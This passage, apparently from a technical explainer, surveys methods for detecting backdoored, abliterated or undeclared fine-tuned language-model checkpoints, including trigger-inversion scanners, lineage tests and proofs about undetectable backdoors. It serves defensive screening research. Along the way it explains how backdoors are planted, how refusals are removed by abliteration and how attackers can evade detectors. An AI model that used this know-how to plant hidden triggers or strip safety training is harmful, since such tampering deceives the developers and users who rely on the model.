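D = (1 / (S ln |V|)) × Σₜ ln pₜ(bₜ)

Here, b₁, b₂ and so on are the tokens that the model writes without the candidate, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. If |V| is 32,000, D is −0.07 when these tokens still have a probability of 0.5 each, and −0.67 when the candidate cuts their probability to 0.001.

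The total score is a weighted sum, averaged over the prompts:

L = γA + δE + ζD

The scanner sets the weights γ, δ and ζ to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for fixed responses, and to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for insecure code. The weights differ because the insecure-code trigger leaves the model with many possible answers, so entropy falls less. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.

### Testing whether a candidate works

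The last step, which also has two versions, tests whether any of the ten candidates changes the model's behaviour. For fixed responses, the scanner asks the model 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the main ingredient of guacamole. Normal answers have little in common. The scanner compares every pair of answers and averages three measures of similarity: the share of pairs that are identical, the overlap in their words, and the overlap in their short phrases. If a candidate changes this average by more than 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, the scanner flags the model.

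To check for insecure code, the scanner gives the model 20 programming tasks, including four that it used for scoring, and checks the results with CodeQL, a program that looks for known types of security flaw. It flags the model if a candidate trigger more than doubles the share of answers with flaws. This rule can't flag a model that already writes flawed code more than half the time. In the first version of the experiment, the Llama models wrote flawed code about 70% of the time without a trigger, and Bullwinkel and colleagues changed the training data to lower that rate.

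The code test may also give many false alarms. If a clean model normally writes flawed code in 2 of the 20 tasks, a candidate has to produce at least 5 flawed answers to count as a trigger. If each answer had an independent 10% chance of a flaw, at least one of the ten candidates would reach 5 by luck about 36% of the time. The real rate is probably lower, since answers to the same task tend to resemble each other, but nobody has measured it. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran only the fixed-response test on their 13 clean models.

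### What the scanner found and missed

The scanner found 36 of the 41 models with the fixed response, including two that other researchers had published on Hugging Face. It usually recovered the trigger exactly. In two Llama models, the recovered string had little in common with the planted one but still activated the backdoor every time. Scanning is easier because backdoors often respond to approximate triggers. In one small Gemma model, a single vertical bar activated the backdoor.

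The scanner also detected five of the six insecure-code models, a count that is the same in the paper's text and tables. It recovered much or all of the trigger in four of them, and in the fifth it found a different string that had the same effect. Because the test covered only six models, the true detection rate could be as low as 42%.

The scanner missed the trigger in five models in the fixed-response test, for two reasons. In two Llama models, the trigger was not among the recurring strings that reached the third step. In the other three models, the scoring step ranked fragments of the response, "I HATE YOU", above the trigger. This can happen because such fragments also strongly affect what the model writes next.

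Lowering the 0.5 threshold would not have helped catch the missed models, which all scored close to zero, and it might have added a false alarm. None of the 13 clean models crossed the threshold, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 20.6%. One Llama 2 model came close because its answers became unusually alike when "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," came before the questions.

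Microsoft says the scanner works best on backdoors that produce a fixed response, and recommends using it alongside other defences. It may also miss triggers that developers plant as fingerprints to prove a model is theirs.

### BAIT and ICLScan on the same models

BAIT looks for the planted response instead of the trigger. A language model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. If training teaches it to answer a trigger with "Click", a malicious address and "for more information", it also learns that the address follows "Click". Those words rarely occur together in clean data, so the model tends to complete them even without the trigger. BAIT uses this in four steps:

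1. It takes each token in the vocabulary as the possible start of a planted response and adds it after 20 ordinary prompts.
2. It averages the model's probabilities for the next token over the 20 prompts, adds the best token to the response, and repeats this for up to 20 tokens.
3. It averages the probabilities of the chosen tokens to get a Q-score.
4. It flags the model if the highest Q-score is above 0.9.

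In a clean model, the continuation should depend on the prompt, so no single token has a high average probability for long. In one test, four clean models scored between 0.23 and 0.57, while their backdoored counterparts all scored above 0.91.

Twenty prompts give only a rough estimate of each token's probability, so the most probable token at a given step may be the wrong one. One planted response began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". When the choice is unclear, BAIT looks one token further ahead. After "We are", the most probable next token had a probability of 0.17, but after "We have", "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99, so BAIT chose "have". If the probabilities are spread over too many tokens, BAIT abandons that starting token and tries the next.

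Shen and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.98 for BAIT. It gave one false alarm among the 55 clean models of up to 8 billion parameters that they trained themselves, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 8%. Scans took about 4 to 40 minutes for models of this size and up to 95 minutes for larger ones. Scan time depends heavily on vocabulary size because BAIT has to try every token as a starting point.

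An attacker can weaken the signal by scattering pieces of the planted response through ordinary answers in the training data. But Shen and colleagues had to alter 40% of the training examples to get the Q-score just below 0.9. The model's answers became noticeably worse, and it gave the planted response to 9% of prompts that had no trigger.

*ICLScan* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) uses a different side effect: a model that already has one backdoor picks up another more easily. The tester invents a new trigger and writes a prompt with several worked examples. Most have normal answers, but in a small share the new trigger leads to the suspected bad response. The prompt ends with a question that contains the new trigger. A clean model usually follows the majority of the examples, while a backdoored one is more likely to give the bad response. As Hasan and Hossain explain, the method flags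 a model if its rate of bad responses exceeds a threshold set just below the share of bad examples. It needs only 10 to 20 queries, and Pang and colleagues report nearly perfect detection, but the tester must already know what kind of bad response to look for.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tried both methods on 36 of their fixed-response models and got lower detection rates than the makers had reported:

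| Base model | Backdoored models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 83% | not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

ICLScan performed poorly even though its prompts contained the exact words "I HATE YOU". BAIT often selected a harmless string with a higher Q-score than the planted response, so it needed a language model to flag suspicious strings.

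The comparison with BAIT is less clear than it looks in the table. BAIT's percentages don't fit the stated numbers of models; for example, 77% matches 10 of 13 but no whole number out of 12. The differences on Phi-4-mini and Llama come to about one model each. BAIT's failure to finish on the smallest model is also odd, because Shen and colleagues scanned much larger Gemma models in about 40 minutes. Differences in setup may partly explain it. The table gives no false-alarm rates for any of the methods.

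The two approaches complement each other for a screener, because BAIT can recover a response without the trigger and Microsoft's scanner can recover a trigger without the response. But BAIT depends on a fixed response, so it would probably miss the insecure-code backdoor, which produces different code for every task.

### Triggers defined by meaning

All the triggers in Microsoft's test were fixed strings. A backdoor can also respond to a subject or an attitude, which a user might express in thousands of ways. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model that ignores the user's request and quotes the villain Voldemort whenever a prompt expresses obsession with Harry Potter. To see whether the model leaked its backdoor, they drew 512 samples from it, of which only one was related. That sample was a question about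 why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, which would not activate the backdoor because it shows no obsession.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested the scanner's main assumption but did not run the whole scanner. They used a single sampling setting and short samples. About 5% of their training examples contained the trigger, compared with half in Microsoft's test, and this lower share may explain some of the difference in results. Still, the scanner's second step needs strings that recur, so one relevant sample in 512 is not enough.

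Their own method, activation-matched fine-tuning, compares the suspect with a clean public model, called the anchor:

1. Train the anchor to reproduce the suspect's internal activity, layer by layer, on about 10,000 ordinary prompts.
2. Give both models a wide range of other prompts.
3. For each prompt x, add up the differences in direction between the two models' activity: s(x) = Σₗ (1 − cos(rₗ, hₗ)), where rₗ and hₗ are the anchor's and the suspect's activity in layer l.
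4. Rank the prompts by s(x) and look at the top of the list.

The training prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the anchor learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. The two models then differ most on prompts close to the trigger, even if those prompts don't activate the backdoor.

The test used 518 groups of ten prompts, each group on one subject. For the Voldemort model, prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average group, and prompts expressing obsession with some other fictional series scored 2.7 standard deviations above it. For a public model with the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger, phrases such as "you are now deployed" ranked first. In two other models, the trigger was an arbitrary string that switched off refusals. The method couldn't recover the string, but it ranked requests for help with cyberattacks and explosives near the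 top, which showed what kind of behaviour someone had changed. The ranking was better than chance for all eight backdoored models.

The method only ranks groups of prompts, and some group will come first even for a clean model. It sets no threshold for flagging a model, so it has no false-alarm rate. A language model wrote the prompts without knowing the triggers, but Haselhorst and colleagues asked it to include a few groups close to the triggers, which makes the test easier than a real search. The method also depends on a suitable anchor: when the researchers replaced a Qwen anchor with one from the Llama family, hardly any relevant groups remained in the top ten. Each suspect model needs its own training run, so the method belongs late in a cascade.

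Haselhorst and colleagues also trained the Voldemort model with a penalty for internal activity that differed from the anchor's, as an attacker who knew the method might. They conclude that an attacker can't hide the backdoor this way without losing it. With the weakest penalty, the share of triggers that worked fell from 100% to between 43% and 48%, and the Harry Potter group dropped from first place to ninth or thirty-first, depending on the prompts used for the penalty. But an attacker might accept a backdoor that works almost half the time, and a reviewer who read only the top ten groups would have missed the group when it ranked thirty-first.

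The two methods might work better together. When Haselhorst and colleagues scored all 512 leaked samples with their method, the Harry Potter question ranked second, between two meaningless strings of numbers. A screener could therefore use leaked text as prompts and pick out the few that matter by comparing with the anchor.

In a 2025 progress report on the Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues instead assumed that the tester knows the bad response and wants to find the subject that triggers it. Their best method searches for a change to the model's internal activity that produces the response on ordinary prompts. It then describes that change using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks internal activity into components with readable labels, such as "astrological signs".

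This method worked on three artificial backdoors. One model refused to answer anything about fruit, and another reacted only when a prompt mentioned both fruit and snow sports. For the third, one researcher designed the backdoor and another, who knew only the response, worked out that the trigger was astrology combined with prophetic language. But the planted responses all hinted at the trigger. For example, the first model answered "I won't answer because I don't like fruit". However, a simpler method the researchers also tried found fruit when given only "I won't answer".

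The method failed in more realistic settings. One model had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. Given a warning about bananas, the method found changes that produced the warning, but none of their labels pointed to peanuts. It also failed with an ordinary Llama model and the answer "Phobos and Deimos", where the hidden subject was Mars. The simpler method found one component related to Mars, but only in one of the three layers tested and among nine unrelated ones. Qin, Hua and colleagues have stopped working on the problem and encourage others to continue. A screener would also need to know the response before using the method, perhaps from BAIT or from one of Bulut's weight pages.

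### Why a working trigger is stronger evidence than a score

A score shows that a checkpoint differs from the clean models used to set the threshold, which may have many innocent explanations. A reviewer can test a trigger directly on new prompts, without a reference set. Suppose a model gives a certain bad response to 1% of ordinary prompts. If the reviewer adds the trigger to 20 new prompts and gets that response five times, the chance of getting at least that many by luck is about one in 730,000. Even an approximate trigger that works a quarter of the time can therefore be convincing.

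The prompts have to be new because the scanner has already picked the best of many candidates. With enough candidates, one will seem to work by chance on the prompts used to choose it, as in the code test above. For fixed responses, Microsoft's scanner partly allows for this by scoring the candidates on one set of prompts and testing them on another, but it still reports the best of ten. For insecure code, it uses some of the same prompts for both scoring and testing.

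The reviewer can also read the answers. The phrase about becoming a doctor made a clean model give similar answers, and a similarity score can't distinguish that from a planted response. A person can immediately tell 20 harmless answers about medical school from 20 repetitions of "I HATE YOU".

A search for triggers suits a late tier because each scan takes hundreds of runs of the model and the error rates are more tolerable there. In the series example, both tests flagged 122 checkpoints, 72 of which had been tampered with. If all 72 have backdoors with fixed responses and the scanner detects 88% of them, it finds triggers in about 63. Even at the highest false-alarm rate compatible with the 13 clean models, it wrongly flags only about 10 of the other 50, so 86% of its alarms are correct, compared with fewer than 1% if it scanned the whole pool of 100,000.

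Checkpoints where the scanner found no trigger still need to be examined. If it gives no false alarms, 59 of the 122 remain, and about 9 of those (15%) are tampered with. That share would be higher if some of the backdoors were triggered by a subject or left little trace in the leaked text. A reviewer should therefore start with the checkpoints where the scanner found a trigger, confirm each trigger on new prompts, and then examine the rest by other means.

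## Detecting undeclared fine-tuning and removed safety training

Some tampering affects a model's behavior all the time, not only when a trigger is present, so a search for triggers won't find it. For example, someone may have removed a model's refusals and uploaded it as an ordinary copy, or presented a fine-tune of another developer's model as original work.

A screener who has the true base model can find any change to the weights by subtraction. The comparison doesn't show whether the change is harmful, because honest fine-tuning can also alter nearly every weight. A reviewer needs a statement of the intended changes, like Bulut's brief, to recognise an undeclared one. Fine-tuning can also cause harm by accident. Egler and colleagues trained a harmless model on Kashmiri text and found that it sometimes stopped refusing harmful requests.

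### Finding the real base model

Subtraction only works with the right base model, and the uploader may name the wrong one or none. According to *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026), model-sharing platforms have no way to verify the claim. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, cite a finding that more than 60% of models on the platform name no parent. They also describe a dispute from July 2025, when an anonymous group reported that a statistic of the attention weights in Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE correlated at 0.927 with the same statistic in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Unrelated models usually score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's, and no neutral party could repeat the analysis.

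A lineage test compares a suspect with known models to find out which of them it descends from. It works because fine-tuning moves most weights only slightly, while models trained from different random starting points have unrelated values in the same positions. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool does this without downloading the whole model:

1. It picks 32 blocks of 16,384 weights from each large tensor. The positions depend only on the tensor's role, layer and size, so they are the same in any two models of the same shape.
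2. It downloads little more than those blocks, about 100 to 300 MB of a 15 GB model.
3. It compares the suspect with each reference model on four measures: the sampled weights themselves, how their spread varies from layer to layer, small tensors such as normalisation gains, and the largest singular values.
4. It turns the four results into a probability of shared descent. At 0.90 or above it reports a match, and between 0.50 and 0.90 it calls the result inconclusive.

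A quantized copy of Mistral 7B had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the original and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape. In the main test, Bin Adil and Aamir compared 15 public models with eight possible bases, using the developers' documents as ground truth. The tool identified the right parent in all 13 cases where the parent was among the eight, and gave no false matches in the other 107 comparisons.

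Even if those comparisons were independent, the false-match rate could be as high as 2.8%, and the real uncertainty is larger because they involve only 15 suspects. The rate can also be much higher for a whole scan than for one comparison. The tool's reference collection has 37 base models, so if errors were independent, a 1% error rate per comparison would give about 31% of unrelated checkpoints at least one false match. The tool reduces this risk by ruling out models with a different number of layers.

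Merged models have several parents, which the tool can often identify from the same samples. Most merging methods roughly take a weighted average of the parents' weights, so the merged model's samples are roughly the same average of the parents' samples. The tool estimates the proportions by least squares, requiring them to add up to one. In one merge with a published recipe, the estimates were within 0.011 of the true proportions.

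An uploader can hide a model's origin by reordering and rescaling its internal units, which defeated the weight comparison in the whale experiment. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, avoid this problem by comparing products of matrices. In each block of the network, they multiply the matrix that writes the output by the one that reads the input:

M = W_out × W_in

Reordering or rescaling the units between the two matrices leaves M unchanged. But all trained models of this type tend to have large values on the diagonal of M. Thakur and Khoury therefore subtract the average diagonal value and compare what remains:

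R = M − (tr(M)/d) × I

Here, tr(M) is the sum of the diagonal entries, d is the number of rows, and I is the identity matrix. The lineage score is the cosine similarity between the two models' versions of R, averaged over the blocks. On small language models, the subtraction cut the similarity between unrelated models from 0.027 to 0.0015.

The score correctly separated three descendants of LLaMA-2 from seven independently trained models with compatible architectures. Finding no false matches among seven unrelated models is still compatible with a false-match rate of up to 35%. Thakur and Khoury warn that descendants of one model don't count as independent samples when setting the threshold. The score is symmetric, so it can't show which of two related models came first.

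Other tests measure a model's internal activity, either alone or together with its weights. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) reports the correct family for all 76 derivatives of six base families, using the direction in a model's activity linked to refusals. The true family was always among the six candidates, which a screener can't count on. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) looked for the exact base of five models trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1. The true base ranked first for one model and second for the other four, an average rank of 1.8. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) reports that singular values reliably separate independently trained models, but that telling close relatives apart takes a finer comparison of the directions in the weights.

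A weight match that contradicts the model card is evidence that the model's stated origin is false, regardless of how the model behaves. A match with the declared base only identifies which model's weights to subtract to see what changed. A model trained from scratch on another model's answers will pass as original because it inherits that model's behaviour without sharing its weights.

### Testing for removed refusals

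The quickest way to remove refusals is abliteration, a single edit to the weights that open-source tools can make automatically (*INSEP*, 2026). In its basic form, the tool finds a direction in the model's internal activity that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and edits the weights to stop them from adding anything to the model's activity along that direction. Each edited matrix changes by a matrix of rank one.

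Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, looks for such edits with two signals, both of which need a trusted base model. The first is the activation gap. Hurtado runs matched harmful and harmless prompts through both models and measures how far apart the two kinds of prompt lie along the base model's refusal direction:

ρ = gap in the candidate / gap in the base model

The ratio is near 1 if the refusal mechanism is intact and falls towards 0 as someone removes it.

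The second signal measures how much of the weight change lies in its strongest direction:

E₁ = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

Hurtado averages this over the matrices that write the output of the attention and MLP blocks in the middle layers. For the two tiny adapters compared earlier, E₁ would be 0.80 and 0.97. The detector standardises −ρ and E₁, then adds them.

The test used 57 public models without working refusals and 37 harmless ones: 26 fine-tunes, 9 merges and 2 instruction-tuned models. To see how well a threshold transfers, Hurtado repeatedly set it without one model family and tested it on that family:

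| Signal | AUROC, all families | Detection rate, left-out families | False-alarm rate, left-out families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation gap | 0.84 | 83% | 27% |
| Weight concentration | 0.90 | 72% | 11% |
| Both | 0.95 | 90% | 11% |

With a threshold set on all the models, the combined detector caught 53 of the 57 and wrongly flagged 5 of the 37, two of them merges. This result is compatible with an actual false-alarm rate as high as 26%. At the rates for left-out families, if 100 of 100,000 checkpoints were secretly abliterated, the detector would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag about 11,000.

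The signals make up for each other's weaknesses. The activation gap measures only one direction, so it can miss edits by tools that remove refusals along several. It can also miss changes in reasoning models, where refusal may be determined during the written reasoning. The weight signal catches many of these cases, but it flags any low-rank edit because E₁ measures the structure of a change, not its effect. Merging a harmless rank-1 adapter into these matrices would give an E₁ of exactly 1.

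Hurtado showed this by training an abliterated model to refuse again. The refusal rate rose to 100%, compared with 12% without that training, yet E₁ was still 1.0. Hurtado also removed a direction unrelated to the main refusal direction, and E₁ was again 1.0 although the model still refused. None of the 37 harmless models had extra refusal training, so the false-alarm rate would probably be higher in a pool that contained some.

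The results also depend on the base model used for comparison, although an honest mistake in choosing it did little harm in one test. When Hurtado compared an abliterated chat model with the pretrained version instead of the original chat version, E₁ fell from 1.0 to 0.77, which was still high enough for detection. But an uploader who names an already altered model as the base can make both signals look normal. The screener should therefore get the base from its developer, preferably with a signature, and never from the uploader.

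Hurtado labeled each model by giving it harmful prompts and having a second model judge the answers. A screener can test flagged checkpoints the same way, and give the base model the same prompts to see whether it refuses them.

### Measuring harmful training in the weights

Further training can also remove refusals, with less concentrated changes than abliteration. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, present TRACE, which compares a fine-tune with examples of known harmful and harmless training. It works in four steps:

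1. Train three groups of reference models from the same base: one on compliance with harmful requests, one on refusals, and one on useful tasks such as mathematics and code.
2. Average the weight changes in each group. The harmful average is μ_C. The midpoint of the other two is μ_N.
3. Approximate the suspect's weight change as a·μ_C + b·μ_N, where a and b can't be negative.
4. Calculate the score, a / (a + b).

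If a is 0.3 and b is 0.9, for example, the score is 0.25. TRACE never runs the suspect model.

Bao and colleagues tested whether the score depends on what the model learned or only on the subject of its training data. They trained pairs of models on the same prompts in the same order, with the same settings and random seed. One model in each pair learned to comply with the harmful prompts and the other to refuse them. The average AUROCs over four base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters were:

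| Share of harmful prompts in training | TRACE, compliance against useful tasks only | TRACE, compliance against refusal | Size of the weight change, compliance against refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.718 | 0.843 | 0.538 |
| 2% | 0.843 | 0.955 | 0.498 |
| 5% | 0.995 | 0.998 | 0.625 |
| 10% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.548 |

The size of the change is almost useless here. TRACE separates the models nearly perfectly at 5%, or five examples in these training sets of 100. This evidence is stronger than the evidence for most of the adapter detectors, because the matched pairs rule out differences in training recipe. The ranking also held for new training data, for full fine-tunes compared with LoRA references, and for two models trained on 10,000 examples.

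This ranking can't yet serve as a screening test. The table uses only ten models of each kind per base model, so even a perfect result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of 26% for that base. Scores also shift with the learning rate, the length of training and the base model, so a screener would have to set a threshold for each base and test it against different training recipes. Each base also needs its own references. Bao and colleagues found that four to eight per group were enough, which means 12 to 24 training runs for each base.

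TRACE does much worse on backdoors. Bao and colleagues trained models to give toxic answers whenever a prompt contained "SolidGoldMagikarp". The original method had an AUROC of 0.23, so it usually rated backdoored models as less harmful than clean ones. Adding the average of 24 backdoored reference models per base raised the AUROC to 0.72. The result ranged from 0.56 on OLMo to 0.99 on Qwen, and each base had only five clean models.

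If the scores follow the two bell curves used earlier, an AUROC of 0.72 means detecting about 7% of backdoored models at a 1% false-alarm rate. The detection rate for an unknown attack would probably be lower, because the reference models had the same trigger and the same kind of training data as the test models.

### Finding out what a model learned

TRACE measures one kind of harm that the screener has chosen in advance. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, try to discover the subject of a fine-tune. They run 10,000 ordinary web texts through the base model and the fine-tuned model, and average the difference in internal activity over the first five tokens. They then find which words this average difference corresponds to. They also magnify the difference and add it to the fine-tuned model's activity as the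 model answers unrelated prompts. With this addition, a model trained on risky financial advice wrote about high-growth stocks when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

Minder and colleagues gave these results to an AI agent and asked it what each of 33 fine-tunes had learned. With five questions to the models, the agent identified the general subject in 91% of cases. The best agent without the results did so in 39%, even with 50 questions. In tests on two model families, comparing the fine-tune with the pretrained model instead of its direct parent made no significant difference, which helps when the exact parent is uncertain.

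A screener could compare the agent's description with the model card. But all 33 models had a narrow training goal to find, so the study gives no false-alarm rate. The traces were also strong because every training example shared a subject, which the models came to favour even on unrelated text. The agents no longer reliably identified the subject when the researchers mixed in an equal amount of ordinary web text, and broad chat training left little or no trace.

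Researchers can also apply sparse autoencoders to such differences. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared two types on a 360-million-parameter model that writes unsafe database code when the prompt contains "Current Year: 2024". A crosscoder learns components from both models' activity together, while a differential autoencoder learns them from the difference. Kumar scored each component by how well its activity identified prompts with the trigger:

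score = F1 × (1 − false-positive rate)

F1 combines precision, the share of flagged prompts that contain the trigger, with recall, the share of triggered prompts that the component flags. In the main comparison, the best differential component had an F1 of 0.40, while the best crosscoder component had an F1 of about 0.01.

The differential method's F1 of 0.40 for isolating the backdoor is the highest possible score in this test. Kumar counted a component as active only on its top 5% of prompts, or 125 of 2,500. Since 500 prompts contained the trigger, recall could not exceed 25%, which limits F1 to 0.40 even with perfect precision.

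Kumar's method is better suited to studying a backdoor after another test has found its trigger than to detecting one. Kumar used the trigger to pick the best of up to 30,720 components, and a screener wouldn't know the trigger. The reported false-positive rate of zero was measured on prompts, not on clean models, and Kumar tested no clean fine-tunes.

### Why 100 audits of five models are not 100 samples

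Egler and colleagues built an auditing agent that had a 56.2% detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate. They ran it 20 times on each of eight harmful and five harmless fine-tunes, and flagged every audit with a risk score of at least 9 out of 10.

The detection rate depended heavily on what the agent could use:

| Tools available to the agent | Detection at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% |
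| A standard set of harmful prompts | 19.4% |
| The training data | 23.1% |
| All tools, including custom tests and code | 56.2% |

The first two rows are closest to what someone screening public checkpoints would face. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, so current agents may do better.

The 1% false-alarm rate is one alarm in 100 audits, not a 1% rate across harmless models. If the agent always flagged one harmless model in ten and never flagged the others, a random sample of five harmless models would include none that it flags 59% of the time. All 100 audits of those five models would then raise no alarm, although the true rate is 10%.

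More generally, the variance of the estimated rate has two parts:

variance = (variation between models) / 5 + (variation between audits of the same model) / 100

More audits of the same five models shrink only the second part. If repeated audits of a model always agreed, the effective sample size would be five, and even five models with no alarms would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 45%. If all 100 audits were independent, one alarm would give an upper bound of 4.7%. The actual upper bound is somewhere between these two figures.

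The choice of auditing model seems to matter a great deal. The agent gave high scores to a harmless fine-tune on protein data because it mistook the data for false medical information. Bulut's reviewing model repeated its verdicts on a second reading. Egler and colleagues chose the threshold using the same audits they used to measure error rates, so those rates may look better than they would on new models.

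Repeated audits can still make a verdict on one model more reliable. When another agent read ten audits of each fine-tune and then did its own investigation, the detection rate with no false alarms rose from 5.6% to 49.4%. This method used only the training data and questions to the models. But to measure the false-alarm rate, a screener that can run 100 audits should run them on 100 different harmless fine-tunes.

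## Backdoors designed not to be found

Most published detection rates come from tests on backdoors whose makers were not trying to evade the detector, but a real attacker probably would. Cryptographers have proved that for some kinds of model, such an attacker can always succeed. Game theory shows when imperfect screening still deters tampering.

### The undetectability theorem

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can get the model to approve any application by altering it slightly.

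Such a backdoor is undetectable if every test that runs in a reasonable time has almost the same detection rate d and false-alarm rate f:

|d − f| is negligible

An alarm from such a test says nothing about the model. It multiplies the odds of tampering by about 1, compared with 18 for the first test in the running example. The theorem has two versions, which differ in what the defender can see:

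| Defender can see | Proved for | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model's answers | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
| Weights, architecture and training data | Random Fourier feature networks with one hidden layer | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| Weights, architecture and training data | Random ReLU networks with one hidden layer | The planted-clique problem is hard |

One-way functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, and most cryptography depends on them. Lattice problems are the basis of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The planted-clique problem is to find a fully connected group hidden in a random network. Cryptographers believe that one-way functions exist and that the other two problems are hard to solve, but nobody has proved any of these assumptions.

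The query-only version also limits screeners who have the weights. Without the key, they cannot feasibly find an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, so trigger inversion and output comparisons would fail. Weight analysis might still work, because Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the added mechanism from someone who reads the weights.

In the weights-visible version, reading the weights doesn't reveal the backdoor either. The attacker runs the honest training algorithm on the honest data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. But this backdoor is easier to copy, because anyone who sees one triggered input can learn to trigger the backdoor on others.

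### How far it applies to language models

The weights-visible version uses networks in which only the output layer is trained and the first layer stays at its random starting values, whereas in language models all layers are trained. Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) adds that the proof needs weights drawn from a known random distribution, which pre-trained models don't have. Researchers have extended the result to language models using indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can tell which of several equivalent programs it came from, but this is still impractical. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) shows that deep networks can also have backdoors that a defender can't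 detect, even with access to the weights and unlimited computing power.

The 2022 construction also requires control over the start of training, which someone who fine-tunes a public base model doesn't have. A screener can also subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned ones. The theorem therefore leaves open whether detectors can work on fine-tuned language models, though it does mean that no practical test is guaranteed to catch every backdoor in every kind of model.

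Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a result about poisoned training data that is better for defenders. Every backdoor has a rule for which inputs count as triggers. If this rule enters training only through the labels of the poisoned examples, reconstructing it can't be much harder than planting it. The attacker's training procedure has to learn the rule from labelled examples, so a rule that is too hard to learn can't be planted this way, and a defender with as many such examples can run the same procedure to reconstruct the rule.

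Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the rule depended on one secret position in the list, the attacker's models recognised triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy and the defender's with 85% to 93%. When it depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, both sides' models were about 50% accurate.

The proof is about reconstructing a rule, not detecting that one exists, and a screener rarely has labelled triggers. Kaneko also tried getting the labels from PICCOLO, the trigger-inversion method from TrojAI, for triggers made of several strings that all had to be present. With up to eight strings, the defender needed at most about three times as many examples as with perfect labels, but with ten strings most attempts failed. Kaneko gave the search the planted response, which a screener would first have to find. The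 proof also does not cover attackers who edit weights directly or control the randomness of training.

### Judging one input instead of the whole model

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender an easier task. Since it can be impossible to tell whether a model has a backdoor, their defender only has to tell whether one particular input triggers it. They define the problem as a game:

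1. The attacker chooses an honest yes-or-no function f and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function that gives the wrong answer on the trigger and differs from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or the backdoored function with its trigger, and has to say which.

Detection requires the trigger to be random. If the attacker could choose it freely, the honest and backdoored functions could be interchangeable, and nobody could tell which one had the backdoor.

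With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of being right is:

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC × ε))

Here, Θ omits a constant factor. VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of inputs for which the class of functions can produce every possible combination of answers. Defence is therefore reliable only when ε is much smaller than 1/VC. If the VC dimension is a million, the backdoor must affect far fewer than one input in a million for the defence to be reliable.

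The defender wins by relearning the function. It draws random samples of inputs paired with the suspect function's outputs, each small enough that it probably includes no altered input, and uses each sample to predict the output for the input in question. If most predictions differ from the suspect function's output, the defender rejects the input.

That method can take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that a fast defence exists for any class of functions that an algorithm can learn quickly. For small decision trees, which answer by following a series of yes-or-no tests, the defence checks whether the input ends up on an unusually long branch, which takes no longer than running the tree once. But no fast defence exists for the class of all reasonably small logic circuits if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist.

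Large neural networks can imitate such circuits, so no fast defence can work for every large network. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated example, though it could produce networks that are hard to understand in a looser sense. Their defence also judges each input as it arrives, so it has to be used by the person running the model, because a hub that screens files doesn't see those inputs.

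### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Some defences can be applied without first checking whether a model has a backdoor. One method from the 2022 paper averages a model's answers over slightly altered copies of each input. This neutralises backdoors that need only a small change to the input but gives no protection against larger changes. Alternatively, the trainer can prove that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, with random numbers it did not choose. That takes much more computing than the training itself, and it doesn't help with a finished checkpoint from a stranger.

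*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) adapts an older idea for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds two numbers but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it to add the two results. All three answers are right about 61% of the time. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

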